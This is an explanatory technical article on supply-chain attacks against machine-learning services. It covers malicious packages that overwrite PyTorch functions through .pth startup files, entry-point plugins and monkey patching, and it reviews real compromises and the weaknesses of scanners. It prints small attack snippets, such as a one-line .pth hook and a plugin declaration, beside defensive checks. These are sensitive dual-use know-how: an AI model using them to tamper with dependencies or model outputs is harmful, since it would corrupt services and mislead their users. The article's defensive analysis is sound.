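If the allegations are true, the effects were similar to those researchers have demonstrated in experiments on training. For instance, reversing the optimizer amounts to changing the minus sign in the weight update to a plus. But the alleged attacker was an insider with access to the team's shared files. The press accounts describe altered code and replaced system files but do not mention a package that the team had installed.

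In October 2024, Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* also reported a rumour that the intern had used malicious code connected with Hugging Face. The rumour remains unconfirmed, but if true, it would make the case more like a supply-chain attack. ByteDance confirmed the interference but said the rumoured losses, in the tens of millions of dollars, were exaggerated.

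In a separate case, a Beijing court sentenced an engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as the city's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. This was also an insider attack, since Wang worked for the company whose systems were damaged. These cases show that people do sabotage models when they have a motive and access, but not that anyone has done so through a dependency.

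### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Investigators usually find malicious packages through something other than the intended harm. In the `event-stream` case, the malicious code called an outdated encryption function, and a developer asked why a warning about it kept appearing. Three weeks passed before anyone suspected an attack. Snyk believes the package would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without that warning.

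Even the victim of an attack can be wrong about what happened. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, Copay first said it had released no version containing the malicious code, but later confirmed that several releases had contained it.

An overwrite that only changed a model's answers would leave fewer clues than these thefts did. People notice when money is missing from a wallet, but one wrong label from a photo service looks like an ordinary model error. If the operators found the cause, they might prefer not to publish it. In the ByteDance case, the detailed allegations became public more than two years after the events, and only because the two sides disagreed in public.

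The way researchers classify attacks may also hide some cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) uses malicious packages from past attacks to identify seven ways a package can get its code to run. Overwriting another package's functions is not one of them, because the list covers how the code starts, not what it does next. A package like `semantic-types` would be grouped with thousands of ordinary password stealers that also run code on import.

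The absence of public reports is compatible with no attacks at all or with a fair number of them, because nobody knows how likely an attack is to become public. Suppose there had been ten attacks on models of this kind. If each had a 5% chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each had a 50% chance, the probability would be about 0.1%.

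A better reason to think that such attacks are rare is that most attackers want money. A stolen wallet key or cloud password is valuable immediately, and the same code works on every victim. To benefit from changing a model, an attacker has to know which service uses it, adapt the code to that service, and have something to gain from a wrong answer. A competitor, a government, or a fraudster trying to get past an automated check fits that description better than the people behind the known thefts do. Such attackers would have fewer targets and more reason to stay hidden.

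## Why does reviewing the direct dependencies not find it?

A team that reviews third-party code usually starts with the packages it lists as dependencies. For the photo service, these are PyTorch, TorchVision and Pillow. A developer could read every line of all three, find nothing wrong, and still run a model whose outputs another package had changed.

### The code can be several levels down

PyTorch requires Jinja2, a package for filling in text templates, and Jinja2 requires MarkupSafe, which makes text safe to display on a web page. MarkupSafe isn't on the photo service's list of dependencies or on PyTorch's. But if some part of the program imports it, its code can replace PyTorch's functions as easily as a direct dependency's code could.

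Gao and colleagues argue that machine-learning projects are more exposed because they have more dependencies. They compared PyPI packages from popular machine-learning projects with packages from popular Linux projects on GitHub. They counted 305 dependencies for transformers, the most of any package, and no package from the Linux projects had more than 150.

The paper's count of 14 dependencies for requests includes tools for developing the package, and its chart suggests that the other counts include such tools too. The chart shows more dependencies for psutil, a package that reports on a computer's memory and processor, than for either TensorFlow or PyTorch. psutil needs no other package to run, although its developers use many tools to test it. The counts therefore seem to include extras, which are optional groups of dependencies that a package declares for testing, documentation or special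 features. pip installs extras only when the user asks for them.

A plain installation of transformers is far smaller. Recent releases directly require about ten packages, which bring in roughly ten more, depending on the version and the operating system. Running `pip install --dry-run transformers` in an empty environment lists the packages without installing them. PyTorch is not among them because it is an optional dependency.

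The larger count matters more to the people who develop transformers, since a compromised testing tool on their machines could steal the credentials they use to publish the package. Something similar happened to LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language-model services. In March 2026, an attacker used an access token stolen through Trivy, a security scanner, to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM (박, 2026, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*). LiteLLM's users could have read everything they had installed without coming across Trivy.

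A team can reasonably read 20 packages once, but the review covers only the versions the team read, and `semantic-types` was harmless for its first month on PyPI.

### A package can run without an import

An installed package can run code even if nothing in the program imports it, because it may contain a startup hook. A reviewer who skips packages that are never imported can therefore miss the attack. Python normally begins by running a standard module called `site`, which looks in the `site-packages` folder for files ending in `.pth`. Warsaw (2026) explains in *PEP 829*, a proposal to change the language, that these files have two functions. Most lines name a folder where Python should also search for modules. But if a line starts with `import`, Python executes the whole line as code, which can include several statements separated by semicolons.

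The `helper` package from the π example could include a file called `helper.pth` with one line:

```python
import helper
```

After that, a program that imports only PyTorch would still print 3.0 for `torch.pi`. This crude version would also load PyTorch whenever anyone ran Python in that environment, even to use pip, and people would probably notice the delay. Python's import hooks avoid this delay by running code only when a program loads a particular module. Monitoring products use these hooks to modify libraries, so a reviewer who finds a startup file should check whether it installs an import hook.

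The `site` module also tries to import a module called `sitecustomize`, which administrators use for settings that apply to every Python program on a machine. A package can supply this module too.

Startup files have legitimate uses, so finding one is only weak evidence of an attack. For example, coverage.py, which measures how much of a program its tests run, uses a `.pth` file to measure any other Python processes the tests start, as its developer explains in the discussion of *PEP 829*.

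Starting Python with the `-S` option turns off both mechanisms. It also stops Python from searching `site-packages`, so operators have to add that folder in another way, and packages that depend on startup files may stop working.

### Two attacks through startup files

Attackers used startup files in two popular AI packages in autumn 2026. LiteLLM was the first, on 21 October. According to Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, version 1.107.0 put three extra files in `site-packages`:

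- `cook.pth` contained only the words `import cook`.
- `cook.py` stole passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that LiteLLM stores for language-model services.
- `sitecustomize.py` started a background program that repeated the theft every hour and could download and run more code.

The malicious code ran whenever any Python program started in that environment, including pip, so trying to repair the installation with pip would have run it again. 박 therefore advises deleting the files before reinstalling.

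Reading the project's public source code would not have revealed the attack, because the three files were not in it. The source archive on PyPI contained one suspicious line, `data = "cook"`, which made the build tool copy a folder into the finished package. The folder was missing from the archive. Singh found nothing malicious in the two companion packages that this version required.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM's staff accidentally made public in May and failed to revoke. In October, the attacker used it to obtain an access token with full control of the company's GitHub projects, then stole tokens belonging to two engineers. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but that week the company was allowing any two engineers to trigger and approve one. The attacker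 pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the source, triggered the release with one token and approved it with another.

The second attack, on 17 November, involved `agent-framework`, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis published by the security company Wiz, describes two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, released 33 minutes apart. Each contained a `.pth` file that started a password stealer. The names in the code made it look like telemetry, the routine reporting of how software is used. The second version used different file names, so anyone who searched only for the first version's file names would have missed it.

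The public source of `agent-framework` was clean too, and the project had no release labelled 1.26.1. Read takes this as a sign that someone built the package outside the normal process and uploaded it directly, but the cause was unconfirmed when the analysis appeared. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* calls `agent-framework` a meta-package, which exists mainly to install other packages. A reviewer would expect it to contain very little code and might not inspect it.

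Neither analysis describes a change to a model, but code that runs in every Python process could also overwrite PyTorch's functions in any program that used them. LiteLLM's background program would have let the attacker add such code later.

In both cases, a reviewer who examined the installed files instead of the repository could have found the startup file with a simple text search:

```
grep -n "^import" /path/to/site-packages/*.pth
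```

This lists the lines that Python would execute, without starting Python and setting them off. It doesn't find `sitecustomize.py`, which needs a separate check.

### What Python 3.15 changes

Python 3.15 discourages executable lines in `.pth` files but does not block them. It came out on 9 October 2026, according to the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15* (2026), and includes a revised version of Warsaw's proposal. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?* dates the proposal's acceptance to 24 April.

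A package can now name its startup function in a file ending in `.start`. An entry such as `helper:begin` makes Python import `helper` and call its function `begin`. Python's developers have deprecated executable lines in `.pth` files, meaning they plan to end support for them. For now, Python still runs these lines unless the package also has a `.start` file of the same name. It mentions the deprecation only to users who ask for detailed messages. The deprecation lasts three years. According to the discussion of *PEP 829*, Python will then silently ignore such lines for two more years.

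The attack on LiteLLM came twelve days after the release of Python 3.15 and would have worked on that version. The deprecation doesn't cover `sitecustomize.py`, and a future attacker could use a `.start` file instead.

Python's Steering Council, which decides on changes to the language, accepted *PEP 829* but asked for the text to acknowledge that a malicious package could still run code at startup. The council expected the change to help reviewers, who will be able to read the name of the function that runs instead of a line of arbitrary code.

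### Plugins that frameworks load automatically

A package can also declare an entry point, a named function that other programs can find and call. Some frameworks use entry points to load plugins from every installed package that offers one.

PyTorch has done this since version 2.5. At the end of `import torch`, it looks for entry points in a group called `torch.backends` and calls each one. This lets chip makers add support for their hardware without asking users to import another package. Any installed package can join the group by adding two lines to its project file:

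```toml
[project.entry-points."torch.backends"]
helper = "helper:begin"
```

If `begin` sets `torch.pi` to 3.0, every program in that environment that imports PyTorch gets the altered value. PyTorch defines `pi` before `begin` changes it, so PyTorch does not undo the change.

vLLM, a popular program for running language models as a service, loads plugins from a group called `vllm.general_plugins`. It does so in each process it starts, because large models often run across several processes.

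| Mechanism | When the package's code runs | How operators can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Executable line in a `.pth` file | Whenever Python starts | Start Python with `-S` |
| `sitecustomize.py` | Whenever Python starts | Start Python with `-S` |
| `torch.backends` entry point | When a program imports PyTorch | Set `TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD=0` |
| `vllm.general_plugins` entry point | When vLLM starts a process | List the permitted plugins in `VLLM_PLUGINS` |

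A service that runs on ordinary processors or NVIDIA's chips does not need PyTorch's automatic plugin loading, so its operators can usually turn it off without losing anything. Operators who need plugins can check which packages provide them by searching for `torch.backends` in the `entry_points.txt` files, where installed packages list their entry points. The search should find only packages that support special hardware.

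### A harmful line can look like a fix

Suppose a reviewer does open the right file. The line that does the damage may still look ordinary, because some packages change others for good reasons. In version 1.24, for example, NumPy removed the name `numpy.float`, and older programs that used it stopped working. A common remedy was to put the name back:

```python
import numpy
numpy.float = float
```

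This line has the same form as `torch.pi = 3.0`. It helps to check whether the name already existed, because replacing an existing function can change every program that calls it. Restoring a missing name can affect a program that already worked only if that program checks whether the name exists.

Some legitimate packages replace existing functions. Liger Kernel, a package that speeds up the training of language models, replaces parts of the transformers library with faster versions when the user calls a function to do so. A reviewer who sees such a replacement can't tell at a glance whether the new function gives the same results as the old one.

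Gao and colleagues exploit this in their softmax example. In code comments, they describe the replacement as a "better softmax function" and say the overwrite avoids changing the rest of the package. They also use `functools.wraps`, a standard Python tool that gives a replacement function the name and description of the original. Programmers use it routinely, so it would not arouse suspicion.

Anyone who reads that function can see the arithmetic, but to see the harm, a reviewer has to know that some services detect model theft by comparing the two highest probabilities. A security engineer may not know this, and a machine-learning engineer who does may not be looking for sabotage. Gao and colleagues recommend that experts in machine-learning security assess any overwrite.

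The maintainers who review a contribution may also know nothing about the program it will harm. The maintainer of a file-handling package sees a few lines that mention TorchVision, and the photo service is one of thousands of programs that might run them.

The service's developers see the wrong labels but not the cause. They would probably suspect the model, the pictures or a recent change to their own code. An ordinary error would produce a report naming the functions involved, but an overwritten function that returns a plausible answer produces no error. Reinstalling PyTorch would change nothing because its files already match the published release. A recent update to a file-handling package would be one of the last things the developers checked, although they could eventually identify it by removing packages one at a time and repeating the same requests.

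### What pinning, hashes and signatures establish

Pinning a dependency means requiring one exact version, such as `agent-framework==1.26.0`, instead of a range such as `agent-framework>=1.26`. Pinning protects against malicious new releases. Aikido lists loose version requirements among the ways people received the malicious versions of `agent-framework`, and 박 reports that LiteLLM warned PyPI users who had installed it without pinning the version.

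The malicious LiteLLM release was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The two malicious `agent-framework` releases were available for about 40 minutes in total, based on the times in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026). A service pinned to an earlier version was safe unless its developers updated it during those periods, but many services were not pinned. 박 cites an estimate by Wiz that the malicious LiteLLM version was downloaded about 49,000 times, though that count includes automatic copies and doesn't show how many machines ran it.

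Pins also have to cover transitive dependencies. If the photo service pins only PyTorch, TorchVision and Pillow, pip can still install a new release of fsspec. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package.

Developers can also wait a few days before adopting a new release. Some installers support this, including uv, which can ignore anything published after a chosen date. A delay would have avoided both attacks, but only because other people found the malicious code first. Both packages stole passwords and contacted outside servers, which probably helped investigators find them quickly. An overwrite that did neither might go unnoticed for longer than the delay. `semantic-types` did contact a server, and it still stayed on PyPI for four months after its malicious code appeared.

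Checking a package's hash is stricter than checking its version number, because pip can refuse any file whose hash differs from the one the developer recorded earlier. This would have blocked the malicious `torchtriton` package, whose contents differed from the genuine one. But if the developer records the hash of a release that is already malicious, pip will accept that release every time.

A signature shows which person or system produced a file. After the attack in March, LiteLLM began signing its container images (ready-to-run copies of the program) and adopted Trusted Publishing, under which PyPI accepts a release from a designated automated system instead of relying on a long-lived password. 박 points out that these protections were in place in October. The attacker took control of the official release system, which then built, signed and published the malicious code, so the signature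 correctly identified the system that built it.

A software bill of materials, which lists the packages and versions in a program, mainly helps after an attack. A company that keeps one can quickly find the machines that had LiteLLM 1.107.0.

The table compares that attack with one closer to the MLSys paper's threat model, in which fsspec's maintainers accept a harmful overwrite and publish it in a normal release:

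| Measure | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Overwrite accepted into a new fsspec release |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pins or recorded hashes | Protect users who stay on an earlier version | Protect users until they update |
| Signature from the official release system | Valid | Valid |
| Inventory of packages | Identifies affected machines once the attack is known | Identifies affected machines once the attack is known |
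| Comparison with the public source | Reveals the added files | Finds no difference |

These measures establish which code the service installed or where it came from, but not whether fsspec overwrites one of PyTorch's functions. Pinning can even prolong an attack, because a service pinned to the malicious release keeps it after the maintainers have published a clean one.

### How often developers discuss these risks

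Gao and colleagues also tried to measure how much attention developers pay to supply-chain security. They collected 549,635 issues and pull requests from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub, as of 31 October 2024. An issue is a public report or question about a project, and a pull request is a proposed change to its code.

Two language models sorted this material. GPT-3.5 filtered everything first, keeping any item that might relate to a list of safeguards, such as pinning versions or removing unused dependencies. GPT-4 then labelled which safeguards each remaining item discussed, implemented or implied. Two security researchers checked the results by hand on 200 pull requests. The models found 97.8% of the relevant items (recall), and 78.9% of the items they selected were relevant (precision).

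The precision means that about a fifth of the selected items were unrelated to the safeguards. The recall is harder to interpret. A recall of 97.8% requires at least 45 relevant items (44 found out of 45). Yet in most of the large projects, the models marked only 1 to 4% of items as relevant, so 200 pull requests drawn evenly from the whole collection should contain fewer than ten. The paper describes the sample as random, but it may have come mainly from items that GPT-3.5 had already kept. In that case, the check is little evidence of how many relevant discussions GPT-3.5 discarded. Alternatively, the researchers may have counted each safeguard separately, so that one pull request could supply several items.

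The share of relevant items varied widely between projects:

| Project | Issues and pull requests | Relevant to supply-chain security | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-For-Beginners, a Microsoft course | 279 | 39 | 13.98% |
| PyTorch Lightning | 17,225 | 743 | 4.31% |
| transformers | 28,867 | 883 | 3.06% |
| TensorFlow | 60,711 | 1,108 | 1.83% |
| PyTorch | 119,366 | 1,668 | 1.40% |
| Keras | 18,293 | 160 | 0.87% |

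Gao and colleagues conclude that the basic frameworks lag behind the applications built on them, but the percentages are weak evidence for this. By that measure, a beginners' course would be ten times as careful as PyTorch. PyTorch had more relevant discussions than any other project the paper lists, and its share is low partly because its developers discuss so much else.

Version pinning came up at least ten times in 21 of the 50 projects, while sandboxing came up that often in only six. Most developers in the discussions wanted pinning so that their software would work the same way each time, and were not thinking about attacks, although pinning still protects them.

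The researchers repeated the analysis on 302,033 issues and pull requests from 50 popular Linux projects. The overall pattern was similar, with shares ranging from 0.32% to 12.79% among the Linux projects that the paper lists. The study therefore gives no evidence that machine-learning developers are less aware of the problem than other developers. Gao and colleagues argue that machine-learning developers need to be more aware, because attackers can target their models as well as their machines.

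Counting discussions measures security only indirectly. A project can review its dependencies carefully without discussing it publicly, and people often report serious flaws privately. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies that keep their code and security rules internal. The study also covers general safeguards, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would recognise one package overwriting another's function.

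In most projects the paper examined, maintainers accepted about 75 to 90% of closed proposals related to security, but PyTorch accepted 737 of 1,148 (64.2%) and Keras 60%. The paper gives no acceptance rate for other proposals, so PyTorch and Keras may be stricter about all proposals. PyTorch's figure also depends on how the researchers counted, because a bot adds most accepted changes to the code and GitHub then marks the pull request as closed, not merged.

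Two of the rejected proposals concerned packages in the photo service. In 2024, a contributor suggested that PyTorch stop requiring fsspec and networkx, citing the risk of supply-chain attacks. Gao and colleagues quote a PyTorch maintainer who replied, "I'm not sure the value of landing this PR." The maintainer argued that fsspec is not a large package, that many people install PyTorch with its distributed computing features, and that more of them were using the feature for saving models across several machines.

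The maintainer has a point about usage, since dropping the requirement would protect only people who had no other reason to install fsspec. The argument about size is weaker, because a small package can overwrite PyTorch's functions as easily as a large one. With a startup file, it could do so even for users who never use the features that require the package.

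## Why do malware scanners and code analysers miss it?

PyPI receives thousands of contributions a week, too many for people to read, so security companies and researchers use automatic scanners. Most scanners look for things that known malware does, such as opening a connection, starting another program or reading a file of passwords. A line like `torch.pi = 3.0` does none of these. A tool could search for overwrites directly, but it would also find many harmless ones.

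### What the detectors look for

Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, examined known malware line by line. They took a random sample of 370 packages from a registry of 9,536 malicious ones that had appeared on PyPI, and labelled every suspicious feature they found. The 2,962 labels fall into 47 kinds, which the researchers put in seven groups:

| Group | Labels | Typical example |
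|---|---|---|
| How the code runs | 708 | Sending a command to the operating system |
| Avoiding detection | 688 | Disguising code as meaningless text |
| Package description | 519 | A false author's name |
| Effects on the computer | 411 | Collecting details of the machine |
| When the code runs | 291 | During installation |
| Theft of data | 174 | Sending out passwords |
| Network use | 171 | Downloading another program |

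None of the 47 kinds is overwriting another package's variables or functions. The closest is replacing the install command in `setup.py`, a file that can run when pip installs a package. That changes what happens during installation, not how PyTorch behaves afterwards. `setup.py` contained 86% of the labelled features, so a scanner built on this evidence would focus on a file that attackers don't need for an overwrite.

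The list doesn't rule out that some of the attackers used overwriting, because a package like `semantic-types` might be labelled only as stealing data. The sample could also have missed packages that use overwriting. If the registry had contained ten, there would have been about a 67% chance that none was among the 370 sampled.

The most common label, with 384 occurrences, was error suppression, which means catching an error and continuing without reporting it. The `try`/`except` wrapper in the π example does this, but so does a lot of harmless code, so error suppression is little help in finding malicious packages. In *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI*, Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell (2021) ran the security checker Bandit on 197,726 packages. Bandit reported at least one problem in about 46% of them, and careless error handling was among the most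 common types.

Bandit looks for unsafe functions, weak encryption, passwords written into the code and similar mistakes. It has no rule to detect code that overwrites another module's variables. It also examines each statement largely on its own, without following how values move through the program.

GuardDog is a free malware scanner from the monitoring company Datadog. Its original rules, which Datadog Security Labs described, cover signs such as a replaced install command, disguised code and code hidden inside an image. An older list from Datadog also includes clipboard access, hidden processes and downloaded programs. Neither list has a rule for one package changing another, although users can add their own rules.

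Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Guarddog 3.0* (2026) describes GuardDog's older rules as too narrow and too closely fitted to known malware. It says the current version rates a package as high risk only if one file contains both a capability, such as network access, and a sign of a threat. A replacement softmax function only does arithmetic, so it is unlikely to meet both conditions.

### Detectors that learn from examples

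Other detectors learn from examples instead of written rules. *A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages* (Samaana, Costa and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained on 138 malicious packages and 5,193 popular ones. Four of its eight features indicate how carefully someone prepared the package: a valid home page, a valid author's email address, a complete settings file and consistent licence information. The other four are an install command, a suspicious web address, a very long string, and lines of code that call functions for tasks such as opening files or connections.

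On packages it had not seen, the detector caught 105 of 143 malicious ones (73%) and raised no false alarms on 397 harmless ones. The paper reports a higher score, 90%, because its measure averages the results for harmless and malicious packages.

The 38 malicious packages that it missed were copies of popular packages with harmful code added. Of the packages in the test, they are the closest to the MLSys paper's scenario. A compromised release of fsspec would look even more ordinary, because it would have a genuine home page and maintainers, and a consistent licence. Adding `torch.pi = 3.0` to it would change none of the eight features.

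*DySec* (2025) presents a detector that watches what packages do during installation, using probes in the operating system and in running programs. The detector reached 95.99% accuracy on 14,271 packages, about half of them malicious. It also flagged 11 packages that PyPI had treated as harmless. The researchers confirmed six as malicious, and PyPI removed four.

Since pip does not import a package when installing it, an overwrite in `__init__.py` would not normally run during this test. Even if the tester also imported the package, the overwrite would not open a file or connection or start a process. If the test machine didn't have PyTorch, the wrapper would skip the overwrite.

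These designs support the MLSys paper's argument that the usual tools look for the wrong signs, although Gao and colleagues did not test that argument on any named scanner.

### Five scanners and a compiled extension

*(A)iSpy* describes a related attack, a malicious C++ extension for ONNX Runtime that alters a model during training. It reports that none of five tools (ClamAV, LOKI, CAPA, Malcat and YARA) flagged the extension's compiled files.

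The five tools do different jobs, so their results are not five independent judgements that the extension was safe. ClamAV is an antivirus program that compares files with known malware. YARA searches files for patterns its users supply, and LOKI uses YARA patterns, along with other checks, to look for traces of known attacks. CAPA lists what a compiled program appears able to do, and Malcat helps analysts inspect files.

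The researchers attribute the result to public rule sets that don't cover malicious code in machine-learning runtimes, which is plausible. The result is unsurprising for tools that recognise known malware, because the researchers had written the extension themselves and no existing rule could have described it.

Somebody could now write a rule to detect this particular extension, but a general rule would be much harder to write. The extension multiplies, compares and selects numbers in a model's calculations, as legitimate accelerators do, and it doesn't open connections or start other programs. So a scanner would have to work out why the code changes those numbers.

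### Searching for the overwrite itself

Gao and colleagues propose a more direct check, in which a tool would analyse the source code of every direct and transitive dependency for attempts to change global variables in other packages or local variables in other stack frames. Engineers who understand machine-learning security would then assess the findings. The paper compares this check with existing tools that flag risky calls such as `exec`, which runs text as code.

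The simplest version doesn't need to run the package. Python's standard `ast` module converts source code into a syntax tree, a structure that shows which parts of a statement are names, values and assignments. A short program can then search the tree:

```python
import ast

source = """
import torch
torch.pi = 3.0
"""

tree = ast.parse(source)
imported = {
    alias.asname or alias.name.split(".")[0]
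    for node in ast.walk(tree) if isinstance(node, ast.Import)
    for alias in node.names
}

for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if (isinstance(node, ast.Attribute)
            and isinstance(node.ctx, ast.Store)
            and isinstance(node.value, ast.Name)
            and node.value.id in imported):
        print(node.lineno, ast.unparse(node))    # 3 torch.pi
```

The program first collects the names that `import` statements create. It then looks for assignments to anything accessed through those names, and reports line 3. The search covers the whole tree, so it also finds the assignment if it is in a `try` block.

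This version would also find `F.softmax = softmax`, which installs the misleading softmax function in the MLSys paper. It would miss `F.InterpolationMode.AREA = ...`, which assigns one level deeper, and anything loaded with `from ... import ...`. A programmer could fix both gaps in a few lines, add a rule for writes to `f_locals`, and exclude a package's changes to its own modules.

Other ways of writing the same change require the analyser to know more:

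| How the code makes the change | What the analyser has to work out |
|---|---|
| `torch.pi = 3.0` | That `torch` is another package |
| `setattr(torch, "pi", 3.0)` | That `setattr` performs an assignment |
| `vars(torch)["pi"] = 3.0` | That `vars` returns the module's own dictionary |
| `setattr(torch, name, value)` | What `name` contains when the line runs |
| `setattr(target, name, value)` | Which object `target` refers to as well |
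| A compiled extension | What the machine instructions do |

The first three are easy once someone has written the rules. The fourth is harder because the program may build the name while it runs, for example from a settings file. The malicious code in `semantic-types` took this form. Boychenko shows code that loops through pairs of method names and uses `setattr` to replace each method of the `Keypair` class.

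A cautious analyser could still have caught that loop by reporting any use of `setattr` on an imported class, even if it could not identify which methods change. If the code also chooses its target while running, the analyser has to either ignore the line or report every `setattr` call whose target it cannot identify. Reporting them all produces more false alarms, because many ordinary programs use `setattr`, for instance to copy settings into an object.

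Better engineering can reduce this problem but can't remove it. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no analyser can correctly decide for every program whether that program will ever change `torch.pi`. Any tool that always gives an answer will miss some overwrites, report some that never happen, or both.

Compiled extensions are a larger gap because a tool that reads only Python source cannot analyse them. It can at least list the files it could not examine. NumPy and PyTorch will always have files on that list, but a small package that was previously all Python deserves a closer look if it gains a compiled file.

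Gao and colleagues recommend detecting disguised code by dynamic analysis, which means running the code and observing it. A tester could import each dependency on a machine that has PyTorch and compare PyTorch's variables before and after. This would reveal a change made during the test, however the attacker had written the code, even in C. Such a test would have missed the malicious code in `event-stream`, which stayed encrypted in every project except the Bitcoin wallet it was written for.

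### Finding a pattern and judging its effect

An analyser that finds an overwrite must still determine whether the overwrite is harmful. Chen and Li (2026), in *Python Import as an Execution Boundary*, measured a similar difficulty with bugs that occur when Python imports a module. They collected 1,429 of these bugs from 1,302 projects and built a set of 228 paired programs, mostly from them. One program in each pair contains the bug and the other the fix.

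They then tested two common code checkers. Pylint can report circular imports, and Pyright can report imports of modules that it cannot find. Chen and Li ran each checker on the faults that matched its rule, first in the shortened programs and then in the original packages:

| Programs | Checker | Found the fault before the repair | Found the fault, and stopped warning after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
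| Shortened | Pylint | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 (30.0%) |
| Shortened | Pyright | 48 of 48 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| Original | Pylint | 14 of 30 | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| Original | Pyright | 12 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Both checkers found every fault in the shortened programs, but most of their warnings remained after the developers had fixed the problem. This happened because many fixes make the flagged pattern harmless without removing it. For example, if two modules import each other, a developer can move one import into a function so that it runs later. The circular import remains, so Pylint still reports it, but the program no longer fails.

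The checkers also found only about half the faults in the original packages. Real projects have their own folder layouts, settings and dependencies, which can affect what a checker reports. A tool that looks reliable on short examples may therefore do much worse on a working service's dependencies.

The study did not test overwriting, so these percentages don't predict how well an overwrite checker would work. But such a checker would face the same difficulty, because it can detect that a package replaces softmax but not whether the replacement changes a model's answers. Chen and Li distinguish between an operation, its effect and its possible consequence. A search of the syntax tree finds only the operation. In their example, the operation is an assignment, its effect is to switch off a security check on encrypted connections, and the possible consequence is that someone intercepts the traffic.

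### How often do harmless packages overwrite each other?

Gao and colleagues base their proposal partly on the premise that "packages rarely modify each other's code". They give no figures for this, and whether it is true depends on what counts as a modification.

Changing another package's settings is common. PyTorch users can write `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = True` to let it search for faster routines on NVIDIA's chips. Pillow refuses to open extremely large pictures, which could exhaust a computer's memory, unless a program changes its global variable `MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS`. Both are documented settings that programs change by assigning to another package's variables. Changing Pillow's setting also switches off a protection, so an analyser can't ignore all settings.

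Replacing functions is less common, but several kinds of machine-learning tools do it. The experiment tracker MLflow, which records the settings and results of training runs, can wrap other libraries' training functions so that users don't have to add recording code. Tracing tools such as OpenTelemetry wrap functions to measure how long requests take. Liger Kernel also replaces functions.

Some legitimate tools alter modules much more extensively than the MLSys attacks do. *PyTracer* (Chatelain, Yong and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that finds calculations in which small rounding errors grow into large ones. To record the calculations, the program intercepts imports, makes an altered copy of each module it traces and puts the copy in `sys.modules`. By default, it tries to wrap everything in the module except names that Python reserves for special purposes. It generates many of the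 wrappers from text at run time, and it replaces Python's built-in `type` function so that wrapped objects still appear to have their original types.

PyTracer has been used on SciPy and scikit-learn, two widely used scientific libraries. An overwrite checker monitoring PyTracer at runtime would report a very large number of changes, all of them intended. Checking only its source code might miss most of these changes, because the names it overwrites don't appear there.

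In *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025) applied such monitoring to 1,463 projects. Their tool inserts checks into third-party libraries and Python itself while a project's tests run, and it helped them find 121 bugs. They don't count how many functions it replaces.

Developers mostly use tools like these two during testing, so checking the packages installed on the live server should produce fewer harmless results than checking a developer's machine.

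Even if few packages overwrite others, many services may contain one that does and would need review. If 1% of packages did so and were spread evenly across services, a service with 50 packages would have a 39% chance of containing at least one, and a service with 300 would have a 95% chance.

### How many alerts would be false?

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector for ordinary malware on packages collected from PyPI over 37 days, after tuning it to flag only 0.1% of harmless packages. It found 42.59% of the malicious packages (92) and raised 81 false alarms. A small team could handle that workload of fewer than five alerts a day, about half of them correct, but keeping false alarms this low meant missing more than half of the malware.

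A search for overwrites would probably do worse, because malicious overwrites seem to be much rarer than ordinary malware. The following figures are invented to illustrate the problem. Suppose that a scanner checks 100,000 releases. Ten contain a malicious overwrite, and 2,000 contain a harmless one:

| Type of release | Number | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious overwrite | 10 | 8 |
| Harmless overwrite | 2,000 | 2,000 |
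| No overwrite | 97,990 | 0 |

The scanner in this example catches 8 of the 10 attacks, and every overwrite it reports is real. But only 8 of its 2,008 alerts, or 0.4%, point to an attack. If an engineer needed half an hour to check each alert, the team would need about 1,000 hours to find the eight malicious releases.

The scanner would raise fewer false alarms if it reported only overwrites that are new in the release and affect a function in a major machine-learning framework. If this left 50 of the harmless cases and all eight attacks, 14% of the alerts would be correct. But the rule would miss any attack that changed something else, such as a function in Python's `math` module.

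Searching every dependency for overwrites may be impractical for PyPI as a whole but quite manageable for a single service, such as the photo service. At the same 2% rate of harmless overwrites, a service with 50 packages would have one package to review on average. Its operators could read that package's code once, record the overwrites they accept, and afterwards look only at changes.

### Review by language models

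A language model could do some of this reading, because it can examine a replacement function and describe what it does. Socket, the company that reported `semantic-types`, has an AI scanner, and Boychenko's article shows the scanner's analysis of that package. Boychenko also writes that the company's free tools can flag monkey patching when a developer installs a package or proposes a change to a project, which makes Socket an exception among the detectors described above.

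The article comes from the company that sells the scanner, and it doesn't report how often the scanner misses harmful overwrites or flags harmless ones. `semantic-types` was also a fairly easy case. Its code also sent private keys to an outside network, so a reviewer could have rejected the package without considering the overwrite.

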